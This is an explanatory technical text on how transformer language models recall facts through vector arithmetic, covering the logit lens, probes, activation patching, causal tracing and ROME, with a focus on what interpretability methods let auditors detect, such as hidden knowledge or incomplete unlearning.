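# Factual recall as vector arithmetic in language models, and what it allows auditors to detect

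## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what it means to audit its knowledge

In factual recall, a language model completes a text with information from its training rather than from the prompt. Given "The capital of Poland is", for example, most models continue with "Warsaw". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Poland, capital, Warsaw), and study how the model gets from the subject and relation to the object. For some relations, part of this computation is close to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state or applying one linear map to it. An outsider might be able to identify such a simple computation, even for facts that the model doesn't state or that its developer has tried to remove.

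### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each of the five words as one token. An embedding matrix turns every token into a vector, with a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in some large ones. The model then carries one running vector per token position through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

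Attention heads copy information between positions. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ set how much the head takes from each position up to $i$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. At least one head has to do this for the Poland prompt, because the model predicts the next word from the vector at "is", and the embedding of "is" contains nothing about Poland. The MLP layer (FFN in some papers, for feed-forward network) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

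Heads and MLP layers never overwrite the stream. They only add to it:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + o$$

Here $x$ is the vector before the update and $o$ is the component's output. The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the components have added along the way, $x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + o_1 + \dots + o_n$. The score of a token $t$ is the dot product of this sum with the token's own vector $u_t$ in the unembedding, so, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream just before the end, the score splits up in the same way:

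$$u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_t \cdot x_0 + u_t \cdot o_1 + \dots + u_t \cdot o_n$$

We can then compute how much a single MLP layer contributed to "Warsaw" and how much to "Poland". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this calculation as direct logit attribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of addition, information also stays in the stream until a later component deletes it. A state can therefore easily hold information that the answer doesn't need.

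Suppose the vector at "is" points towards "Poland" before some layer and towards "Warsaw" after it. The layer's output $o$ is then roughly the difference between the two, and we can read it as "capital of" if it stays nearly the same from one country to the next. The update formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested empirically. Every transformer component adds its output to the stream, whatever it computes, and since $o$ is a nonlinear function of $x$, the model could in principle produce an unrelated $o$ for each country. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a shared offset vector for capitals in GPT-2 Medium. A weaker hypothesis is that the relation is an affine map, $Wx + b$, in which the vector from subject to object may vary with the subject, but only linearly.

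### The precedent in word vectors

The idea is much older than transformers. In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson treated animal words as points in a space and relations as differences between points, so that an analogy formed a parallelogram. It became famous forty years later, when Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained models that give each word one fixed vector, learned by predicting words from their neighbours. To complete the analogy "France is to Paris as Italy is to what", they computed

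$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy}$$

and took the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was Rome. On a test of about 19,500 such questions their best model got 65.6% right. The errors were sometimes charming: asked for the symbol of uranium by analogy with copper and Cu, the vectors gave plutonium. Averaging the offset over ten example pairs instead of one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

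Mikolov and colleagues note in a parenthesis that they exclude the question's words from the search. When Linzen (2016) left those words in, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word (Italy, in the example) in 93% of cases and the other pair's answer (Paris) in another 5%. So "lands near Rome" is true only in the sense that Rome is the nearest word once Italy and Paris are excluded. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the offsets within a relation are not similar enough to move the point all the way to the answer.

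Linzen also tried baselines that don't add the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 70% of the questions about plurals, and moving in the *opposite* direction from the offset solved 45%. "Bananas" is so close to "banana" that almost any small step from "banana" ends nearest to "bananas". A correct answer on such questions is therefore very weak evidence that the space encodes a plural direction.

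Success also depends heavily on the relation. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a test with 40 relations and 99,200 questions. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 28.5% on this test, compared with 80.4% on the older one from Mikolov and colleagues. The paper also tested vectors computed from word counts. Their accuracy was 69 to 79% for countries and capitals and 17 to 29% for countries and languages, depending on how many neighbouring words were included in the counts, and zero for animals and their shelters.

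Merullo and colleagues read these results as a failure on relations that are not one-to-one, though Gladkova and colleagues don't describe them that way. The geometry gives this reading some support. If a single vector $r$ took every country to its language, then Bolivia $+\,r$ and Peru $+\,r$ would both equal Spanish, so Bolivia and Peru would need to have the same vector. Accepting the nearest word instead of requiring an exact match loosens this constraint but doesn't remove it. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because pairs such as actor and actress are one-to-one and reached only 20 to 25% with the count-based vectors. In Linzen's experiments, naming the country for a given capital succeeded 90% of the time, while naming the capital for a given country succeeded only 53% of the time, though the pairs were the same. For American cities, many of which share a state, naming the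 state succeeded 69% of the time and naming the city 17%.

A transformer has far more machinery than a table of word vectors, so the successes and failures of word-vector arithmetic may not carry over to it. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, found that analogies from six language models fit the parallelogram better than people's analogies do, but they measured the fit in GloVe's vector space. Finding out whether the models do anything similar internally requires examining their internal states as well as their answers.

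### Reading a state and changing it

The cheapest way to inspect a state is the logit lens. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

$$\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)\, W_U)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, LN is the normalisation step and $W_U$ the unembedding. In GPT-2, the predictions that come out converge fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer. Other models are less obliging. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens struggled to extract predictions from BLOOM and from a small OPT model, and in GPT-Neo it favoured certain vocabulary items until the very end of the network. The tuned lens, which that paper introduced, first passes each state through a learned affine map. If "Warsaw" is missing from a logit-lens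 readout, then, the reason may be that the middle layers store it in a different coordinate system from the last one.

A probe avoids this problem by learning where in the internal state to find a property. Researchers collect internal states for many inputs, label each with the property (such as a country's continent), and train a small classifier to predict the label from the state. But the classifier may memorise the labels rather than find information in the states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a control for this. Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels to the words, trained the same kind of probe on them, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while nonlinear ones often scored well on the random labels too, which they could do only by memorising. Belinkov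 also notes that probes extract a fair amount from networks with random weights, so a raw accuracy of, say, 88% means little without a baseline.

Unlike the lens and the probe, activation patching changes the model's activations as it runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An auditor runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, for instance, the output of one MLP layer. The auditor then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and checks whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the method isolates components that handle the landmark and leaves out those that handle English grammar or the fact that the answer is a place.

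Copying states from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether those states are *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are *necessary*. A component can pass the first test and nearly fail the second, because networks sometimes contain other components that can take over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect that the experimenters had knocked out.

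These techniques test for different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. A successful probe shows that information is present in a state, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues still warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, that conclusions from presence alone need care, and recent experiments support the warning. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate, so the correct value was present but had no effect on the output.

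*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) covers the converse problem, that a probe may rely on parts of the state the model ignores. The study used a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split the state into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. An auditor looking only at the probe's weights could not have told the groups apart.

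### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor here is anyone who has to establish what a model knows, whether a developer's own safety team or an outside evaluator. One thing such a person may need to find out is whether the model holds a fact that it doesn't state. Hidden knowledge means facts that one can recover from a model's internal states better than from its outputs. The definition is comparative, so a test for it needs two measurements on the same items. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which concerns yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, has a design that carries over well:

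$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

This is the accuracy of a linear readout minus the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers. The experimenters chose the layer using separate items, so that picking the best layer after the fact could not inflate the result. They also required the readout to flip when the evidence in the question flipped, and sham and random directions to score at chance.

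Auditors can also check unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as a person's private data or instructions for making a weapon. Asking the model is a poor test because unlearning usually targets the answers themselves. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a late layer could add a vector that cancels "Warsaw" just before the output, while the middle layers carry it as before. The model would then fail to name Poland's capital without having lost the fact.

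A readout can give a false alarm, reporting a fact the model doesn't hold, or miss a fact the model does hold. One kind of false alarm is easy to overlook with factual recall. If a probe has learned from its training labels that Poland goes with Warsaw, it can give the right answer from a state that only identifies Poland, even though the knowledge is in the probe and not the model. Testing on countries that weren't in the probe's training data prevents this error, but not the one Linzen exposed, where the right answer happens to be the subject's nearest neighbour. A miss may happen because the lens doesn't suit the model, the auditor looked at the wrong layer, or the encoding isn't linear. When checking whether a fact was unlearned, an auditor could therefore reject a removal that worked because of a false alarm, or approve a model that still contains the fact because of a miss.

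Information that a model stores but doesn't use may still matter, depending on what the auditor is worried about. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) is otherwise critical of probes but accepts that they are suited to testing whether a model stores sensitive information. In its example, a probe identifies the speaker from the internal states of wav2vec2-base, a speech model, with 94.5% balanced accuracy. It matters little for privacy whether the model uses the speaker's identity, since someone else could. An auditor who wants to predict the model's behavior also needs evidence from patching or deletion.

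Nearly all of these methods require access to the model's weights and internal states, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack. They can get text and sometimes the scores of the most likely next tokens, and those scores do contain some useful information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained probes to recover details that the question hadn't mentioned. The probes recovered almost everything from the internal states. Probes on the top output scores still recovered properties of the object in question, such as its material and size, about as well as probes on tuned-lens readouts of similar dimension, and to some degree details of the background. However, all of that information came from the image, whereas an auditor of factual knowledge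 is looking for what the model learned in training.

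## The capital-city vector in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium is a 24-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Merullo and colleagues chose it to examine closely, partly by hand, whether a model recalls a capital city by adding a vector. They first observed the model producing an answer, then moved a piece of that computation into unrelated text to test whether it had the same effect there.

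### How "Warsaw" appears

The prompt contains a question about the capital of France, the answer "Paris", and a question about the capital of Poland. Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer at the position where the second answer should come. Counting layers from 0, as they do, the top token up to layer 14 is noise such as "A", "No" or "St". From layer 15 to layer 18 it is "Poland". At layer 19 it switches to "Warsaw", which stays on top until the last layer, 23. Merullo and colleagues describe this in programming terms, with the model first preparing an argument (the country) and then applying a function that returns the capital.

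The switch happens at layer 19, the twentieth of 24, after more than three quarters of the network has run. Summaries of the experiment often place it in the middle layers, but an auditor who inspected only those layers of GPT-2 Medium would have seen neither Poland nor Warsaw. Merullo and colleagues studied six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion, and put the switch about two thirds of the way through.

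Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) replicated the pattern in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts without a worked example. The country became visible at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Merullo and colleagues describe the final layers as a phase in which the model has its answer and stops updating, but Lv and colleagues found that the probability of the capital drops sharply in the last two layers. A plot of ranks doesn't show this drop, because a token can keep its rank while its probability falls. When Lv and colleagues undid the damping in the last layer, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

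### Moving the vector to another country

At layer 19, the residual stream decodes to "Poland" just before the MLP layer adds its output $o_{19}$, and to "Warsaw" just after. If $o_{19}$ means something like "capital of", it should work on other countries too. To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector and ran the model on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which naturally continues with "China" and contains no hint of capitals. When they replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector and let the attention heads run as usual, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

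They repeated this for other countries, and for two other tasks with vectors taken from one example each:

| Task | Source of the vector | Right answer comes first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Poland to Warsaw | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower to upper case | brown to Brown | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | abolish to abolished | 7.8% | about 19% |

Measured by mean reciprocal rank, the right capital moved from about rank 10 to about rank 3 on average. This measure averages $1/\text{rank}$ over all cases, so a first place counts a hundred times as much as a hundredth place. The right capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases, and these account for nearly two thirds of the total behind the final average of about $1/3$. In the remaining cases, the right capital sits at around rank 6 or 7 by the same measure, which means "from 10th to 3rd" somewhat overstates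 the typical result.

The vector came from a country, but it also worked on American states. State capitals rose from about rank 17 to rank 4, and only 20% of cases showed no effect. For the 37% of countries where the vector had no effect, Merullo and colleagues suspect that the country and its capital appeared together too rarely in the training data for the model to link them. That is plausible, but tokenization may also be a cause. In the uppercasing task, the vector did worse on words such as "Purple" that the tokenizer splits into pieces, and it also splits the names of many capitals. So an auditor can't conclude from a failed transplant that the model hasn't learned the capital.

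A second experiment bears more directly on audits. If the prompt asks for the capital of Poland without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium starts a full sentence with "The" instead of naming the city. In the logit lens, the top token is "Poland" in the five layers before the last and is never "Warsaw". Replacing the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 23 with the capital vector raised the share of correct first words from 5.6% to 33.0%. So for some countries, the model could produce the capital with this intervention, though it wouldn't have done so at that point unaided.

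### A toy version with three countries

Suppose a model has only three dimensions and six words, and that it picks the word whose vector has the highest dot product with the stream:

| Country | Vector | Capital | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | $(-1, 1, 0)$ | Warsaw | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| China | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | Beijing | $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| Kenya | $(-1, -1, 0)$ | Nairobi | $(1, -1, 0)$ |

The first coordinate separates countries from cities, and the other two identify the place. Subtracting Poland from Warsaw gives the offset $o = (2, 0, 0)$. If the stream holds China, adding $o$ produces $(1, 0, 1)$. Beijing then scores $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, Warsaw and Nairobi score 1 each, and China scores 0. Adding the same offset to Kenya gives Nairobi.

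If Nairobi moves to $(1,\ 0.6,\ -0.8)$ and everything else stays the same, Kenya plus the offset is still $(1, -1, 0)$, but Nairobi's score is now $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, while Beijing's is 1. The model therefore outputs Beijing as the capital of Kenya. No fixed vector from the other two pairs can correct this, because getting from Kenya to the new Nairobi takes a different step, $(2,\ 1.6,\ -0.8)$. An affine map could still fit all three pairs, but with so few points that would prove nothing.

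### Does the vector find capitals or just promote cities?

The offset in the toy example contains no information about any country. It has a dot product of 2 with every city and −2 with every country, so it promotes all cities equally, and the country's other two coordinates determine which city scores highest. Any fixed vector $o$ has the same limit, because adding it changes a token's score by $u_t \cdot o$, whatever country the stream $x$ represents. A vector added just before the unembedding therefore promotes the same words each time, and the information that singles out Beijing must already be in $x$. GPT-2 Medium complicates this a little, since it rescales the stream at the end and the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 could react to the first insertion. Still, the vector's direct effect can only be to promote city names in general, while the country information in $x$ determines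 which one scores highest.

The ranks fit this explanation well. Even before the intervention, in nonsense text that mentioned only the country, the right capital ranked about 10th among some 50,000 tokens. "China" already carries a strong trace of "Beijing", much as "bananas" was close to "banana" in the word vectors of the last section. The published ranks cover only the right capitals, so we can't tell whether Shanghai rose along with Beijing. Merullo and colleagues do report that for Armenia the vector produced Vienna, which is the right kind of word for the wrong country, like Beijing for Kenya in the toy model. But this is only one case, and in most failures the top word was still the country itself.

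Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something similar in another language model, Pythia-2.8b, during ordinary recall. They summed the direct contributions of all MLP layers at the last position and compared the correct answer with other answers of the same type. The MLP layers promoted many answers of the right type, such as many sports after "plays the sport of", but did not favor the correct one. This pattern barely changed from one subject to the next.

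Lv and colleagues studied the MLP layer in GPT-2 Small that makes the capital overtake the country. They used linear regression to split its output into a part that depends on the attention heads and a part that is the same for every prompt. Within the plane spanned by the country's and the capital's unembedding vectors, the constant part pointed from country to capital with a cosine similarity of 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the whole output. A random direction in a plane has an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so 0.946 is less striking than it would be in the full space, although a random direction would point away from the capital half the time.

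The same study found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small already turns at least some country names into capitals before the MLP layer acts, so part of the recall takes place outside the component that supplied Merullo and colleagues' vector. When Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP output alone, the country and the capital both got a probability of about zero, even though adding that output changed the model's answer, so an auditor who relied on this decoding would have dismissed the output.

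Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the average outputs of ten attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, over prompts with examples of a task. Adding the vector for capitals at layer 9 of 28 made GPT-J name the capital for a bare country name 83.2% of the time. Applying the unembedding to this vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test how much of the effect comes from the promoted words, they built a different vector that promotes the same top 100 words by the same amounts. It reached 58.1%, so a list of capitals accounts for a good part of the effect. But a vector that matched the original's effect on the whole vocabulary reached only 29.0%, which is hard to explain if the word list is what matters. The comparison with the vectors of Merullo and colleagues is also indirect, because those work only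 in late layers, while function vectors work in early and middle layers and do almost nothing in late ones. A function vector therefore probably triggers further computation instead of moving the residual stream to the answer itself.

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that closely matches the toy model. In it, an answer is $a + b$, where $a$ is a direction shared by all answers to the task and $b$ identifies the item. The subject is $0.1a + b$, so adding $a$ brings it close to the answer. Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer trained on question-and-answer data built this way learns to retrieve $a$ and add it. The proof explains how a model can learn to do this once its words have this geometry, but not why countries and capitals would have it. They limit their account to some tasks with single-token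 answers.

This reading helps an auditor. Unlike a probe trained on many pairs, a vector computed from Poland and Warsaw contains nothing that could link China to Beijing. If adding the vector when the model is asked about China makes Beijing a more likely output, the link must come from the model. The auditor would still need to check that the model then ranks Beijing above other Chinese cities.

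### Recalling an answer and copying it

The vector seems to matter only when the model has to supply the answer from memory. When Merullo and colleagues put "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" in the prompt before the question, GPT-2 Medium's top prediction changed from noise directly to "Warsaw" at layer 16, and was never "Poland".

They also removed MLP layers, starting from the last. Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to recall the answer, and by 17 points when it could copy it. These figures come from a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them, though people often cite them as if they were about facts. In the copying version, the example answer is "silver", so the model can copy "brown" from the text. In the recall version, the example answer is "Silver", so the model has to produce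 "Brown", which isn't in the text. Because the two versions differ by only one letter, the comparison is very well controlled, but knowing the capitalised form of a word is a slightly odd test of factual memory. For capital cities, the accuracy curves of all six models show the same contrast. That comparison is less fair because the copying prompt states the answer, which makes it much easier even before any layers are removed.

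So MLP layers recall and attention heads copy, roughly speaking, but the division is less clear when the prompt contradicts the model's memory. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false capital in the prompt and traced the outcome to individual attention heads. Some heads favoured the capital in the prompt, and others favoured the one the model had memorised.

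A more recent experiment shifted models between the two modes with a vector. For Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, the starting point was pairs of sentences that contain the same wrong answer. One sentence states it as a fact, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The other only mentions the Americas in passing, in a remark about heirloom seeds. They averaged the internal states at the wrong answer over thousands of such sentences from 27 relations and took the difference:

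$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ should make the model treat the sentence as irrelevant and answer from memory, and subtracting it should make the model copy from the sentence. Both worked to some extent. In Gemma2-2B, adding $30v$ at the best layer raised the share of remembered answers from near zero to 66% on one set of questions. Subtracting $3v$ made the model copy the wrong answer in up to 34% of cases where it had not done so before.

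Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it takes a tenth of the steering strength, barely reduces fluency and works at several positions in the prompt. Restoring recall worked only at the wrong answer's own tokens and made the text noticeably less fluent. However, restoring recall had a higher success rate, though the two tests used different prompts. A simpler explanation for some of the asymmetry is that the instructions told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, which Farahani and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the result. Steering towards recall clearly moved attention away from the wrong answer, but the accompanying change in the MLP layers was slight and statistically weak.

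Copying can also interfere with recall directly. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave vision-language models a false statement about a building, a celebrity or an artwork that the models had learned about. Gemma-3-12B still gave the country it had learned for a building in only 2% of cases when the prompt named the building, but in 83% when the prompt showed a photograph of it. When the researchers prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the learned answer. Restoring the MLP outputs from the undisturbed run removed most of this shift. So for names in text, attention to the false statement had been suppressing recall in the MLP layers. With photographs, the model identifies the building too late for this to happen. The gap between text and photographs varies a lot, and the larger Gemma-3-27B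 showed hardly any. Contradicting information in an auditor's prompt can therefore suppress the recall that the audit is supposed to test, which is a reason to leave it out.

### Limits, and a cleaner result in Llama-2-7b

Merullo and colleagues chose layers 18 to 23 because replacing them gave good results. Replacing a single MLP output at any layer from 18 on moved the right answer up the model's ranking by about the same amount, but not to the top. When they repeated the procedure in GPT-J, it worked very well for uppercasing but only weakly for capital cities. Either GPT-J uses a less general method for capital cities or they hadn't found the right layers, and the experiment doesn't show which. An auditor who transplants a vector without success faces the same ambiguity.

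The mechanism also seems confined to one-to-one relations. For a person's nationality, a country's language and an animal's category, the subject never reached the top of the logit lens before the answer did. GPT-2 Medium still got 73% of nationalities and 71% of languages right, so a model can recall a fact without showing this pattern. This evidence comes only from the logit lens, which can miss things.

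Being one-to-one isn't enough either, since noun plurals are one-to-one and the model showed the pattern for only some of them. Todd and colleagues point out that a fixed offset can't work for opposites. If adding $v$ takes "big" to "small" and "small" back to "big", then $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and the two words would have the same vector. Their function vector for opposites still worked on 48% of words, which is one of their reasons for thinking that function vectors do more than shift a word to its neighbour.

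Weak results may also come from looking at the whole internal state when only part of it concerns meaning. The state for "China" also contains information about spelling, capitalisation and grammar, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to filter this out in Llama-2-7b. They started from attention heads that copy a word's meaning and not its exact spelling, which they call concept induction heads. The product $W_O W_V$ of such a head's matrices works as a filter for meaning. Adding up the products for the 80 strongest heads gives a single matrix $L$, which they applied to every word before doing the arithmetic:

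$$L\,\text{Athens} - L\,\text{Greece} + L\,\text{China} \approx L\,\text{Beijing}$$

The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw states. For capitals, this was as accurate as Llama-2-7b's own answers after five worked examples. Summing over all attention heads was less accurate than summing over the 80 selected heads. Keeping only 256 of the filter's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

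The 80% isn't comparable with the 21.3% in GPT-2 Medium, because Feucht and colleagues searched only among the words in each task, while GPT-2 Medium had to choose from its whole vocabulary. But they seem to have left the question's own words in the search, since many of the wrong answers were words from the question. That would make their test stricter than the original one for word vectors. Their result also provides some of the internal evidence for the parallelogram that Liu and colleagues had found lacking in language models. However, Feucht and colleagues did the arithmetic on saved states and never put the result back into the running model, so they haven't shown that Llama-2-7b itself computes capitals this way.

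## Lookup at the subject's name and extraction by attention heads

The capital-city vector in GPT-2 Medium acts late, at the last position of the prompt, and mainly promotes cities in general. The information that identifies Warsaw must reach that position some other way, and several studies have looked for its source at the tokens of the subject's name. They suggest that a model retrieves many facts about Poland as soon as it processes the word "Poland", largely regardless of the question, and that attention heads then carry the requested fact to the last position.

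### Tracing a fact to the end of the name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal states. In a second run they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one saved state $h$, and measured how much of the probability came back:

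$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise},\,h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers work as a memory that takes in a subject and outputs its properties, and that attention later copies the sum of these outputs to the last position.

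To test this, they tried to rewrite single facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a table of keys and values. The key $k$ is the pattern of activity that a subject's name produces inside the layer, and the value is the output $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

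$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle and $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited models answered a rephrased question as intended in 88.1% of cases, compared with 21.3% before editing.

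The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts whether an edit there will succeed, so the edit's success is not good evidence that tracing found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

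These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% must come from the failure at the last layer. But tracing did little better in a wider set of tests with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer, was the closest of the five edits to unlearning.

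Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. In that case, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored or whether it is gone.

### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing locates states that can restore an answer, but not the route by which information travels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the route by blocking attention. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. An attention head computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, and a softmax turns these scores into the weights:

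$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

Normally $m_{ij}$ is zero for every position $j$ up to $i$. Setting it to $-\infty$ where $i$ is the last position and $j$ is a subject token makes the attention weight between them zero, so the last position receives nothing directly from that token. Information could still pass between them in a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked this attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

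Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the critical layers coming earlier. The last position therefore receives the relation first and the information about the subject afterwards. Blocking attention across nine layers doesn't stop information that moved in earlier layers, so these percentages may understate how much the model depends on each set of tokens.

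By the time the last position draws on the subject, the state at the end of the name contains much more than the subject's identity. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that state, took the top 50 tokens and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. Nearly half did in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. The top tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

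This enrichment comes mostly from the early MLP layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers in that part of GPT-2 XL cut the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs there cut it by less than 30%. The measure is loose, however, because a word can appear in a passage about someone without stating a fact about them. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so an auditor shouldn't treat such a list as a record of what the model has learned as fact.

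The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the output of each attention layer at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%.

The heads also do more than copy. When a head layer produced the answer as its top token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the logit lens at the subject's name. An auditor who inspected the name with the logit lens could easily have missed a fact the model was about to state. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the matrices of some head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The attention weights therefore contain some factual associations, which the hypothesis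 of Meng and colleagues leaves out.

### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, is an attempt to explain how the early MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b get from a name to one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. The researchers selected 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gives the right sport a probability above 50%. They used athletes' names because many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two words before it can retrieve basketball.

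The first two attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert them into a state from which a linear map can recover the sport, and later attention heads move the sport to the end of the prompt. One of these heads, in layer 16, does so much of the work that Nanda and colleagues could build a probe from its matrices:

$$\text{score}_s = u_s \cdot W_O W_V\, x$$

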